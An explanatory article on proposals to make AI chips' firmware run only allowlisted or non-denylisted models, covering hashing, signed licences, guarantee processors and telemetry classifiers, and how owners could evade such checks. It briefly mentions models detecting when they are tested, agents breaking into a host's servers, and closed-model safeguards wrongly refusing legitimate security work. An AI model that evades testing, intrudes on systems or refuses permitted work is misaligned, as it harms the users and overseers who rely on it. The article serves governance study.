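# Allowlists and Denylists of AI Models in Chip Firmware

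## What would it mean for a chip to decide which AI models it runs?

Allowlists and denylists of AI models are two proposed ways of building restrictions on AI into the chips that run it. In both designs, low-level software on the chip checks a model against a list before running it. A chip with an allowlist runs only the approved models on the list, while a chip with a denylist runs any model except the banned ones on the list. No company appears to sell either kind of chip. The proposals belong to compute governance, the part of AI policy that works through computing hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) gives the usual reason for focusing on hardware: anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas AI chips are physical objects and a few companies dominate their supply.

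### A downloaded model on a graphics processor

Suppose a small software firm wants its own AI assistant. It downloads an open model to run on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computation. The download consists mainly of weights, which are numbers set during training that determine what the model does. A modest model has about eight billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. The model has open weights because its developer has published the file for anyone to download, copy and modify. If the firm used a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude, it would send its questions to somebody else's servers and never hold the weights.

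To use the model, the firm's software copies the weights into the GPU's memory, and the chip combines them with numbers that stand for the user's text. Running a finished model to get answers is called inference. The firm will probably alter the file as well. It may fine-tune the model, training it a little further on the firm's own examples, such as past letters to customers. It may also quantise the model, storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits instead of 16, the same eight billion weights fit into 4 gigabytes. Quantisation changes every byte of the file but has little effect on the model's behaviour. Engineers call a model changed in any such way a derivative.

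Firmware is the low-level software that controls a chip's hardware, and the manufacturer normally signs it. A signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the public key can check. Signing usually starts from a hash, a short fixed-length value computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. A signature on the firm's original 16-gigabyte download would therefore not match the quantised copy, although the two would answer most questions similarly.

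If firmware checks a model's weights, something must first check the firmware, and this chain of checks has to end in a part that nobody can rewrite. That part, called the root of trust, is the key and code fixed in the chip, on which all its later checks depend. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes such a chain on Nvidia's H100, a GPU for data centres. Nvidia fuses keys into the chip at manufacture, and at start-up the chip verifies the signature on its firmware. The weights are loaded later, as ordinary data, and nothing in the start-up sequence checks them.

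A governed chip is one whose firmware checks which models it may run. The firmware would only test a signature or compare a value with a list. The people who keep the list would make any judgement about whether a model is dangerous.

### The model nobody has listed

A chip with an allowlist and a chip with a denylist both run models that the authority has approved and refuse models that it has banned. They differ only on models that the authority has neither approved nor banned, which the first chip refuses and the second runs.

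When the firm finishes fine-tuning a model, it has a new file that nobody outside has seen, so the file's hash is on no list. An allowlist chip won't run the file until the authority approves it. A denylist chip will run it, unless the original model was on the registry and the chip can recognise derivatives. Each chip would treat the file the same way if it came from a criminal group that had stripped the safety training from a copy of the same model. Omissions by the authority therefore stop harmless work under an allowlist but let a dangerous model through under a denylist.

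Computer security has long used the stricter default. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a control for authorised software, reproduced in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), that calls for a "deny-all, permit-by-exception" policy. NIST's discussion of the control suggests that organisations verify programs with signatures or hashes, either before they run or when the system starts. An organisation that applies this rule to its own computers controls the list and can quickly add a program. A governed chip would make a similar check, but an outside authority would control the list, and the check would constrain the chip's owner. O'Gara and colleagues describe the same reversal in hardware governance generally, where the user may be the attacker rather than the person chip security has mostly protected.

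### Where the comparison comes from

Few papers address this question directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes chips that can perform only selected AI activities among the mechanisms whose development must start early. Its example is a chip that can only do inference, which restricts the kind of work but not the choice of model. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, which asks how to ensure that code and weights run only with a licence that the chip verifies. They wanted to confine a distributed model to approved chips, which is nearly the reverse of confining a chip to approved models. The developer has to build that restriction into what it distributes, so models already published as plain weights do not have it.

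The comparison appears in a single paragraph of *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Scher (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher supposes an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence and considers how governments could verify that nobody continues the forbidden research. One of the paper's 28 mechanisms is to keep chips from running models that could do such research themselves. Scher mentions doing this with an allowlist, a blocklist (called a denylist here) or another method, such as a rule that permits models below a certain size.

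He leans towards the allowlist because nobody can yet reliably determine the upper limit of what a model can do. Testers can show that a model can carry out a piece of research, but failing to show it proves little, since a better prompt or further training might bring the ability out. A denylist would therefore omit models whose abilities nobody had found, and the chips would run them.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but whoever chooses the models for an allowlist faces the same ignorance. Scher suggests that a model might be approved because its developers filtered the training data, made it "unlearn" certain skills, trained it to refuse, or tested it and found it incapable. He adds that all of these methods have significant robustness problems. An honest authority would therefore approve very few models, though a lax one would sign models it did not understand. Under an allowlist,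 users have to wait while the authority decides, whereas under a denylist the public bears the risk in the meantime.

A size rule would not need the registry, since it depends on the number of weights in a model and not on the model's identity. However, size is a poor guide to ability. In discussing the related practice of judging risk by the amount of computation used in training, Reuel and colleagues observe that smaller models can outperform larger ones after targeted training.

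Scher gives this mechanism the lowest priority of the five that deal with declared chips, though he left the least promising ideas out of his catalogue. It covers only chips that inspectors already monitor, and it assumes that the chips' owners cooperate. A rule meant to keep criminals from using a published model would have to work on owners who do not cooperate. Some forum writers have this harder case in mind. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, for example, proposes certificates for models in response to the progress of open weights.

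### Why open models raised the question in 2026

Events in June 2026 showed how differently governments can treat closed and open models. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its newest closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came in an unpublished letter requiring export licences, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Anthropic could not easily screen its users by nationality, so it took both models offline, Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reported. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with additional safeguards.

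In mid-June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights. National Law Review reports that NIST's evaluators called it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. In July they judged it comparable overall to an American model about six months older. Once a developer has released such a model, neither the company nor a government can take it back, as Dawn put it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise starts from the developer's loss of control. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) had already warned in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that preventing the use of powerful weights becomes very challenging once they are public.

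Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove the developer's safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes the security researcher Justin Cappos, who calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless". According to people familiar with the matter cited in CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026), the voluntary pre-release review that the White House set up in August 2026 covers only the most powerful closed models, so it leaves out open-weight ones. Released weights cannot be recalled, so hardware is one of the few remaining points of control, which makes a check on the chip attractive.

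In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. For example, CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used open models to investigate because the safeguards on closed ones wrongly flagged the work as an attack. Nvidia's signature also matters because a check in the firmware of its GPUs would need either its consent or a law that compelled it.

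### What chips check today

No AI chip on sale appears to refuse a model because of its identity. This is a fairly strong inference from the absence of any mention of such a chip. Ansari reviewed the compute-governance literature from 2022 to 2026, sorted its hardware proposals into 20 mechanisms, and rated each for readiness. None is a list of models that a chip may or may not run. The closest is an administrative measure in which a cloud provider declines to deploy an unlicensed model for a customer. Ansari rates the provider's power to deny access as deployable now, but it does not extend to chips that customers own. Barnett and colleagues put hardware mechanisms for restricting computation in their lowest class of readiness, which is reserved for ideas without a working prototype.

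Two existing products come close to this in different ways. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes inference chips from the company Taalas that have one model's weights built permanently into the silicon. Such a chip runs only that model because its circuits contain no other, and it performs no check. The H100 offers confidential computing, which lets the owner of a model encrypt its weights so that they can be decrypted only inside a protected area of approved hardware. This protects a developer's secret weights from theft, but the firm in the example could run its freely downloaded model without using the feature.

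The better-developed proposals for chips concern where a chip is and how much computation it does. To verify location, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes *t* seconds puts the chip within *ct*/2 of the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A ten-millisecond reply puts it within 1,500 kilometres, and using several servers can narrow the area. The result doesn't depend on which model the chip is running.

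The US Congress is also concerned with chips' location. By early December 2026 its leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, but it had not become law. The House China committee said that the bill requires location verification, in a release summarised in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. But according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026), the text that passed a House committee in March does not require manufacturers to add location tracking or a remote off-switch. None of these accounts mentions a check on which models a chip runs.

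Offline licensing limits how much computation a chip can do. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence as a signed file that unlocks a set amount of work on one particular chip. A meter on the chip counts operations or clock cycles, and when the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner obtains another licence. Each licence contains the chip's identity number, so it will not work on another chip, and a serial number, so the owner cannot use it twice. The licence does not specify which models the chip may run, so the owner could use the allowance on an approved model or a banned one.

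Offline licensing and a model check both rely on firmware that tests signatures against a key stored in the chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that existing AI chips could support licensing within a year if they verify their firmware, block a return to older versions of it, and have secure permanent memory. Public documentation suggests that the H100 meets all three conditions. A firmware-only scheme would still be open to physical attack. The estimate covers switching a whole chip on or off. A model check would also have to recognise the model's weights, and none of the three features enables a chip to do that.

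## Where would the check sit, and how would the chip recognise a model?

To apply either list, a system has to check a model's weights after they leave the disk and before the chip computes with them. Proposals place this check in software on the host computer, in the chip's firmware, or in a separate processor that protects the chip. The location determines which data the check can read, who can alter the check, and whether it could be added to chips already in use.

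### The driver, the firmware or a separate guard

The driver is the program on the host computer that passes work to the GPU. It normally handles the data that goes into the GPU's memory and the kernels, which are the small programs the GPU runs. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* favours putting the check here, in the closed driver for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Nvidia could deliver the check for existing chips in an ordinary driver update. Owners of older GPUs could avoid it by keeping an old version of CUDA, but new GPUs tend to work only with recent versions.

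The weakness is that the driver runs on a computer the owner controls. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that an owner can easily modify or replace software. It describes a partial remedy, the trusted execution environment, which is a protected part of a processor that can sign a record of the software it loaded. An inspector could learn from the record whether the official driver was running, but the record would not stop the owner from running another one. The driver can also miss data, because GPUs in large systems often pass it directly to one another (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*).

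Firmware is harder to replace because the chip verifies its signature at start-up. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small processor cores for tasks such as management and security. Some of these cores run a unit that has full access to the GPU, including its memory controllers, so a check there could read the weights where the chip uses them. Existing chips could probably receive the check as an update, but only if Nvidia wrote and signed it. Outsiders would struggle to confirm what closed firmware on a proprietary chip was doing. The small cores are also much slower than the rest of the GPU, so the firmware would probably have to use the GPU's main computing units to hash a large model.

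*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which would seal a dedicated "guarantee processor" with the AI chip in a tamper-proof case. The processor could read all data and instructions that go to and from the chip. If someone broke into the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. The processor could also block the chip if its owner skipped a required update, for example one due every three months. The design would be open source, so rival governments could inspect it. Changing the rules could require signatures from several named parties, so that no government or company could change them alone.

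The full design needs new chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would take one to four years to add it to all leading chip designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. That estimate is too short for a check on published models, because a chip too old to train a frontier model can still run a downloaded one.

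An engineer could add a guarantee processor to existing machines sooner, either in a spare expansion slot or in place of the network controller. Either position can let it read the GPU's memory. However, an attacker could detach it more easily than a processor built into the chip, and a sophisticated attacker might falsify what it reads. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's confidential computing also blocked other companies' devices from reading the GPU's memory directly.

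A check in the driver would therefore restrict only owners who did not try to avoid it. Firmware is the earliest place where a check would be hard to avoid, and putting one there would require Nvidia's cooperation.

### Arrays without labels

A model file usually names its layers, but an uncooperative owner can change those names. The GPU's computing units work on arrays of numbers and instructions to multiply them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which matrix multiplication makes up over 90% of the arithmetic in large language models, but many scientific programs multiply matrices too.

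An allowlist is harder to enforce than a denylist because the chip needs a working test for whether data is a model at all. Suppose a hospital uses a GPU to reconstruct a body scan and loads several gigabytes of measurements. A denylist chip compares the data with its registry, finds no match and runs the job without having to identify the data. An allowlist chip also finds no match, but it has to distinguish the scan, which it should run, from an unlisted model, which it must refuse. If it refuses all unlisted data, it is no longer a general-purpose chip, and if it accepts the owner's word that the data is not a model, the owner can run any model by making the same claim. A denylist chip only has to recognise particular models, but this is still difficult because derivatives differ from the originals and the chip has to match them by similarity.

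Even within AI, it is not obvious what counts as part of a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. Spoczynski and Melara argue that a check must verify the original weights, the adapter and the link between them. A chip that hashed only the original weights would approve them with any adapter, even if no authority had examined the combination.

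The chip could avoid this problem by controlling programs instead of data. It would run only signed programs, and the signed program for running models would verify the weights before using them. Petrie and Aarne discuss a similar scheme in which developers can reach the hardware only through a framework with a limited set of functions. The framework could require them to declare a model's architecture, which would make its size easy to verify. Such a scheme would avoid false alarms, but developers would have to change how they work.

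If the permitted functions include plain matrix multiplication, an owner could assemble a model from them and load its weights as ordinary data. To close this loophole, the authority would have to sign whole programs. The list would then have to cover other software as well as models, so a physicist who wrote a new simulation would need a signature before running it.

Petrie and Aarne also describe a looser arrangement. Developers write their own programs but declare each operation, and the guarantee processor recomputes random portions of the results to test the declarations. A model check could in principle search the record of declarations for arrays that stay the same while multiplying one input after another, as weights do during inference. The record would grow by roughly 10 kilobytes a second for each chip, or a gigabyte a second for a job on 100,000 chips. Nobody appears to have built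 such a check.

The chip could also skip the check for anything below a certain size. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* suggests checking only models that someone has judged dangerously powerful, and Petrie and colleagues mention requiring licences only for computations above a threshold. A chip can measure size without information about what the numbers represent. A threshold of 100 gigabytes would exempt models of up to 200 billion weights at 4 bits each, and nearly everything that fits on a hobbyist's GPU.

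However, a size trigger would still flag a large simulation, and it might miss a large model split across several chips. A 500-gigabyte model spread over eight chips takes up only 62.5 gigabytes on each, so the chips would have to add up their shares. A size trigger would spare most ordinary users the check with little overhead, but an allowlist would still need another test for everything above the threshold.

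### Recognising AI work by its behaviour

The chip might recognise a model from the patterns that AI work leaves in power use and memory traffic. Most researchers in this area want to detect secret training, and they report high accuracy. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cites classifiers that were 95% accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures, but warns that the data, from an MIT computing cluster, may not represent frontier workloads.

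*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier built to separate training from all other work, using nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already report, including power draw, temperature and memory in use. The researchers sampled these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. The classifier was 98.2% accurate and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the runs that were not training. The researchers also disguised training using 20 families of techniques. On families left out of its training data, the classifier's accuracy averaged 92.2% but fell to about 43% on the hardest one.

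These results assume that nobody has tampered with the readings. According to Monfared and colleagues, anyone with privileged access to the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and even the H100 has no sealed log of its use. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that the readings would need hardware protection if the chip's owner might cheat.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a current probe clamped around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 instead of the counters. They recorded 17 open models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier used five seconds of signal to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work, with 97% accuracy on models outside its training data. The owner cannot forge this signal by editing a log, but somebody has to install and protect the probe. The experiment also used only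 one GPU.

None of these classifiers can identify the model a chip is running, only the kind of work it is doing. WAVE, an earlier system that Rahman and Tajdari describe, came closer by distinguishing families of inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy. However, its measuring tool adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes.

A classifier could still help an allowlist by detecting inference, so that the chip could then require an approved model. If the classifier mistook 3% of non-AI jobs for inference, a computing centre that ran 10,000 such jobs a day would have about 300 of them wrongly refused. The 3% comes from the training detector, because neither study measured this error for a model check.

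The tests of evasion do not fit the purpose well either, because both teams disguised training. An owner avoiding an allowlist would instead disguise inference as something other than AI. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%. That is a serious slowdown for a training run that lasts months, but someone who wanted a few answers from a banned model might accept a much larger one.

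When the classifier is unsure, the chip could slow the job down, so that a false alarm would delay the work without stopping it. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated this on a model of Nvidia's A100. An eightfold increase in the delay of one shared cache cut the speed of a matrix multiplication typical of text generation by 80%. The mechanism needs a separate detector to trigger it, which Ma and colleagues leave to other researchers.

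### Hashing a model when it loads

Once the system has identified which numbers to examine, it can hash them as they load and compare the result with the list. A model with one trillion weights stored at 4 bits each occupies 500 gigabytes. Hashing it takes 250 seconds at 2 gigabytes a second and 10 seconds at 50.

The slower rate is realistic for a host computer's main processor. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that such a processor would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models that average 50 gigabytes, which is 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes a second. At that rate, the trillion-weight model would take three to six minutes. Elsewhere they give a slower estimate of several minutes for a single 100-gigabyte model. They say that hashing on the GPU cuts minutes to seconds, but they give no measured rate, so 50 gigabytes a second remains an assumption.

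A company that loads a model and runs it for weeks could tolerate even a six-minute delay, but a researcher who tries dozens of models in a day would lose hours.

A model of this size does not fit on one chip. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least four chips. A standard hash such as SHA-256 processes a file in order, and each step depends on the one before, so the chips cannot simply hash a section each and combine the results to get the hash of the whole file.

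Spoczynski and Melara solve this with a Merkle tree. Each chip hashes its own part, and the system then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. For four parts with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄, where *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end, the root is

*H*( *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) ‖ *H*(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄) ).

A change to any part changes the root, so the list needs only one value for each model. The chips also work in parallel, so eight chips that each hashed 62.5 gigabytes would finish in about 31 seconds at 2 gigabytes a second, or just over one second at 50.

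The tree's root depends on how the model is divided, and software may divide it differently over four chips than over eight, so the authority would have to fix the boundaries of the parts in advance or list a root for each common layout. The hashes that chips send one another must also be reliable, because a single unguarded chip could report the expected value while holding different weights. FlexHEG devices would address this by authenticating the messages between them.

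### Checking again while the model runs

A check at loading leaves time for someone to alter the weights before the chip uses them. Spoczynski and Melara note that when the host computer does the hashing, an attacker can change the model on its way to the GPU or in the GPU's memory. They propose hashing on the GPU itself, which would leave less opportunity for this.

Checking a model only when it loads is less helpful if the possible attacker owns the machine. The owner could load an approved model, pass the check and then overwrite it in memory with another. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes weights in memory, so the chip could not treat every change as an attack. It could lock the approved weights during inference or check them again.

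Repeating the full hash every 30 seconds would keep the chips' hashing units busy a third of the time if each hash took 10 seconds, and would be impossible if each took 250 seconds.

Checking a random sample of the model would take less work. Dividing the 500-gigabyte model into one-megabyte pieces gives 500,000 pieces and a Merkle tree with 19 levels. To verify one piece against the root, the chip needs only that piece and 19 hashes totalling about 600 bytes. If an owner has altered a fraction *f* of the pieces and the chip tests *k* at random, the chance of catching at least one altered piece is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With 1% of the pieces altered, 300 tests give a 95% chance. A completely replaced model would fail the first test, but the tests would miss an adapter stored elsewhere in memory.

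The strictest method would verify the weights each time the chip read them from memory. For a related task, encrypting and authenticating all the data that an H100 exchanges with its memory, Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that the work would take about 11% of the chip's computing power, compared with 0.5% for the data that crosses the link to the host computer. Dedicated circuits could reduce the burden, but only on newly designed chips.

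## How would a chip that runs only signed weights work?

To enforce an allowlist, a chip must hash the weights in its memory and compare the hash with something trustworthy. If the manufacturer stored the whole list on the chip, every new approval would require updating every chip. Signed licences avoid this because the chip stores only the authority's public key, and the owner supplies a licence along with the weights.

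### A licence for one model

No published design appears to describe such a licence in full. The closest is the offline licence in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, which limits how long a chip may operate, regardless of what it runs. Its example allows one chip 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or about eight days at an assumed 1.5 billion cycles a second. A licence for a model could use the same signed format and add a hash of the weights.

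Suppose the software firm has fine-tuned its eight-billion-weight model on past letters to customers and wants to run it on governed chips. It sends the authority the 16-gigabyte file and a 4-bit copy. The authority's staff assess the model and, if they approve it, hash both files themselves. If they accepted hashes from the firm, it could submit a harmless model for testing along with the hash of a different one. They then fill in the licence and sign it with the authority's private key. The result might look like this:

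| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Licence number | 20418 | Lets the authority replace or cancel this licence |
| Weights | Root hash 7c41…e09b | Identifies the exact weights |
| Signer | Licensing authority, key 2 | Selects the public key for the check |
| Permitted chips | Sixteen identity numbers | Confines the model to the firm's own chips |
| Expiry date | 30 June 2027 | Forces a new assessment |
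| Permitted modifications | 4-bit copy with root hash a2d8…51f7; no adapters | Covers versions that the authority has also examined |
| Signature | A value computed from all the fields above | Shows that nobody has altered them |

The licence is a short file that contains no secrets, so the authority can email it. A copy is useless to anyone without the matching weights and a permitted chip. For a popular open model, the authority could permit every governed chip and publish the licence alongside the download, so one approval would cover all the model's users.

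When the firm loads its model, the chip's firmware would go through these steps:

1. It verifies the licence's signature with the stored public key. If anyone has altered a field, such as the expiry date, the signature does not match and the firmware rejects the licence.
2. It looks for the chip's identity number among the permitted chips.
3. It compares the expiry date with the current date.
4. It hashes the weights in memory and compares the result with the hashes on the licence.
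5. If every test succeeds, it locks the weights in memory and lets the computing units use them. If any test fails, it erases the weights and returns an error.

The hash comes last because it can take seconds or minutes on a large model, whereas the other tests are almost instant.

A chip with no network connection cannot reliably check the date, because the owner controls the host computer's clock. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* proposes counting clock cycles instead of days. The chip then has to record which licences it has used, or the owner could load the same one repeatedly. But the memory that an owner cannot rewrite may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence used one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits could accept only 100 licences in its lifetime, and a researcher who tried dozens of models a day would use them up within a week.

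The same design includes an alternative for chips without such memory. When the chip starts up, it sends the regulator a request containing random data, and the regulator signs and returns the request. For a model licence, the reply could include the date, and the chip could count forward from that date until it shut down. Expiry dates would then work, but the owner would need a new reply from the regulator after every restart.

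A hash identifies a particular file, but not how someone made it. The authority can therefore approve the 4-bit copy that the firm submitted, but it cannot usefully permit "light fine-tuning", because the chip cannot distinguish a harmless adjustment from one that removes safeguards. The authority might allow some changes by having the chip make them. For example, if a signed program on the chip quantised approved weights, the result would not need a separate licence.

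### Signatures that publishers already use

Model publishers already sign weights, although no chip checks the signatures. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a standard format for these signatures. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the publisher lists every file in the model with its hash, then signs the list. The list can include settings and datasets as well as weights. Anyone who verifies the signature can confirm who published the model and that nobody has changed it since.

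Several large publishers sign their models. Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs every version of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment by Google's security team with automatic signing on Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, where the signature ties each upload to the user's account. Changing any file in a signed model invalidates the signature, just as it would change a hash. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* therefore tells users to make sure, before verifying a model, that they have not added, removed or modified any file.

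The user's own software checks the signatures on Nvidia's and IBM's models, while in the Kaggle trial the site checked each signature and displayed the result. In both cases, a user can still run a model that has no valid signature. The standard also lets anyone sign a model, even with a key they have just generated. Someone who removes a model's safety training can sign the result, and the signature will verify because that person did publish the file and nobody has changed it since. A governed chip would therefore have to accept only the authority's key or the keys of publishers the authority had approved. It would also need a hash of the weights in memory, since converting a file to another format changes the file's hash even if every weight stays the same.

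The format has an optional section for extra information, and the OpenSSF group is working on adding details such as a model's training data and its compliance with rules. An authority could probably list expiry dates and permitted chips there too, instead of inventing a new format.

### Devices that run only marked networks

Researchers have built something close to an allowlist for a device, though for commercial reasons. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepAttest*, wanted a device to run only neural networks that the user had bought from its manufacturer. Instead of signing a file, the manufacturer hides a mark in the weights. It does this by training the network a little further to minimise

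*L* = *L*₀ + *γ* · mean((*f* − *Xw*)²),

where *L*₀ is the network's ordinary training error, *w* is a list of averaged weights from one layer, *f* is the device's own mark, *X* is a secret matrix, and *γ* sets how much the mark counts. The training pushes *Xw* towards *f* while keeping the ordinary error low. When a network starts, the device copies the marked layer into protected memory, extracts the mark, and stops the network if even one bit is wrong.

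Chen and colleagues tested four image-recognition networks of 1.3 to 277 megabytes. Marking changed their accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Checking once every 100 images increased the time per image by an average of 7.2% and energy use by 4.1% on an Intel processor. On a GPU the increases were 4.4% and 1.2%, but the researchers had to simulate the GPU's protected memory because no GPU on sale had any.

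*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to language models with 1 to 15 billion weights, on an Arm processor running Android. The system checked the mark after every 100 tokens (the pieces of words that a model produces). This increased the time per token by 8.3% to 9.3%, depending on the quantisation, and energy use by 7.0% to 7.3%. Running the whole model in protected memory, which also prevents another model from being substituted, increased the time per token by 473% to 626%.

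The checks take little compute, partly because each one covers only a few layers. If an attacker has replaced 4 of a model's 36 layers, a check of 4 random layers misses the change 61% of the time, but ten such checks all miss it only 0.7% of the time. Models without the mark failed the checks, and so did a marked model after Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned all its layers.

These figures suggest that repeated checks need not slow a chip much. However, the method suits a manufacturer with a few products better than an authority governing millions of chips. Each mark belongs to one device, so someone must retrain the model for every device or give many devices the same mark. Each device must also store the secret matrix to read the mark, and anyone who extracted the secrets could put the mark into a banned model. With a signature, the chip holds only a public key, which nobody can use to forge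 a licence.

The two systems also rely on the operating system. *DeepAttest* begins its first check when the operating system detects that a neural network is about to run, and *AttestLLM* assumes that the operating system can be trusted. That is reasonable for a phone maker worried about resellers, but the owner of a data-centre GPU chooses the operating system and could alter it to report nothing. Both designs include a secure timer that can trigger further checks, but the device still has to find the network in memory. The low overheads therefore don't include the work of recognising a model that its owner is hiding.

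### Weights that only certain chips can read

A developer can also control where a model runs by encrypting its weights with a random key, then encrypting that key with the public key of a particular chip. Only that chip holds the private key needed to recover the weights.

The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a related prototype, built with the company Mithril Security, for leasing a model to someone the owner does not trust. The model runs in a protected area of the borrower's Intel processor. The borrower can use the model but cannot read its weights, and the owner can measure its use and shut it down. The institute cautioned that the prototype was not necessarily ready to deploy, because it ran on ordinary processors and was vulnerable to some hardware attacks.

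Encrypting a model for one chip prevents other chips from running it but does not restrict which other models that chip can run. To enforce an allowlist, the manufacturer would have to make the chip refuse all unencrypted weights. The authority would still have to sign each package, because anyone can use a chip's public key to encrypt a banned model for it. Encryption would therefore add only secrecy to the licence, which is very useful to the developer of a closed model but of no use to people running weights that are already public.

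An authority might also want evidence of what a chip has run. A chip can sign a report of the software installed on it, but *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) points out that such a report guarantees nothing about what the device computes afterwards. The paper describes a stronger technique called proof of execution. The device's root of trust monitors a program while it runs, aborts it if anyone tampers with it, and produces signed evidence only if the program finishes. Scher expects that it will be difficult to get AI chips to prove which models they are running, because so much of their hardware and software is proprietary. A chip could refuse unlicensed weights without reporting anything, but inspectors would then have to trust that its firmware worked.

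### What the signature would prove

A valid licence proves that the authority signed it and that the weights are the ones the authority hashed, but not that the model is safe. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* compares model certificates with the HTTPS certificates that websites use to set up encrypted connections. It acknowledges that engineers know how to encrypt data reliably, whereas nobody knows how to determine conclusively that a model is safe. Web certificates also prove less than the comparison suggests. Let's Encrypt, the certificate authority the paper mentions, checks that an applicant controls a web address, and a fraudulent shop can pass that check as easily as an honest one.

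Tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability. Scher adds that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and that existing evaluations do not handle this well. Researchers also cannot predict a model's abilities well from its training data and computation, so examining how it was trained cannot rule out a dangerous ability either. Scher therefore treats test results only as a sign of where to investigate further.

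Scher argues that this uncertainty favours an allowlist, but the argument works only for models that nobody has tested, not for those that have passed a faulty test. Suppose an authority tests 1,000 models, 20 of which could carry out forbidden research, and identifies 15 of the 20. It would sign the other five under an allowlist or leave them off the registry under a denylist, so governed chips would run them either way.

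An allowlist also shifts the burden of proof to the developer. A developer who wants a licence has a reason to cooperate, so the authority can ask for training records or for permission to fine-tune the model during testing. With a denylist, the authority has to collect its own evidence, perhaps about a foreign developer who has no reason to help.

For models still in development, Scher suggests that an agreement might allow no more than 5% of the training data to be computer code and require a low score on tests of AI research ability. An authority could require both for a licence. The share of code might be easier for inspectors to verify than the absence of an ability, but it is a rough proxy for what a model can do.

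All of this lets the signer demand more evidence before deciding, but it still doesn't provide a sound basis for approval. An expiry date would limit the damage from a mistaken approval, since the authority could retest the model with better methods before renewing the licence. With six-month licences, a mistaken approval would last at most six months if the next tests exposed it, but the authority would have to retest every approved model twice a year.

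### Three rules for approval

The chip would make the same check whatever the authority's reasons for signing, so governments could change the rule for approval without changing the hardware. One possible rule is that a model must pass an evaluation. Two proposals from 2026 suggest other rules that do not require anyone to measure danger.

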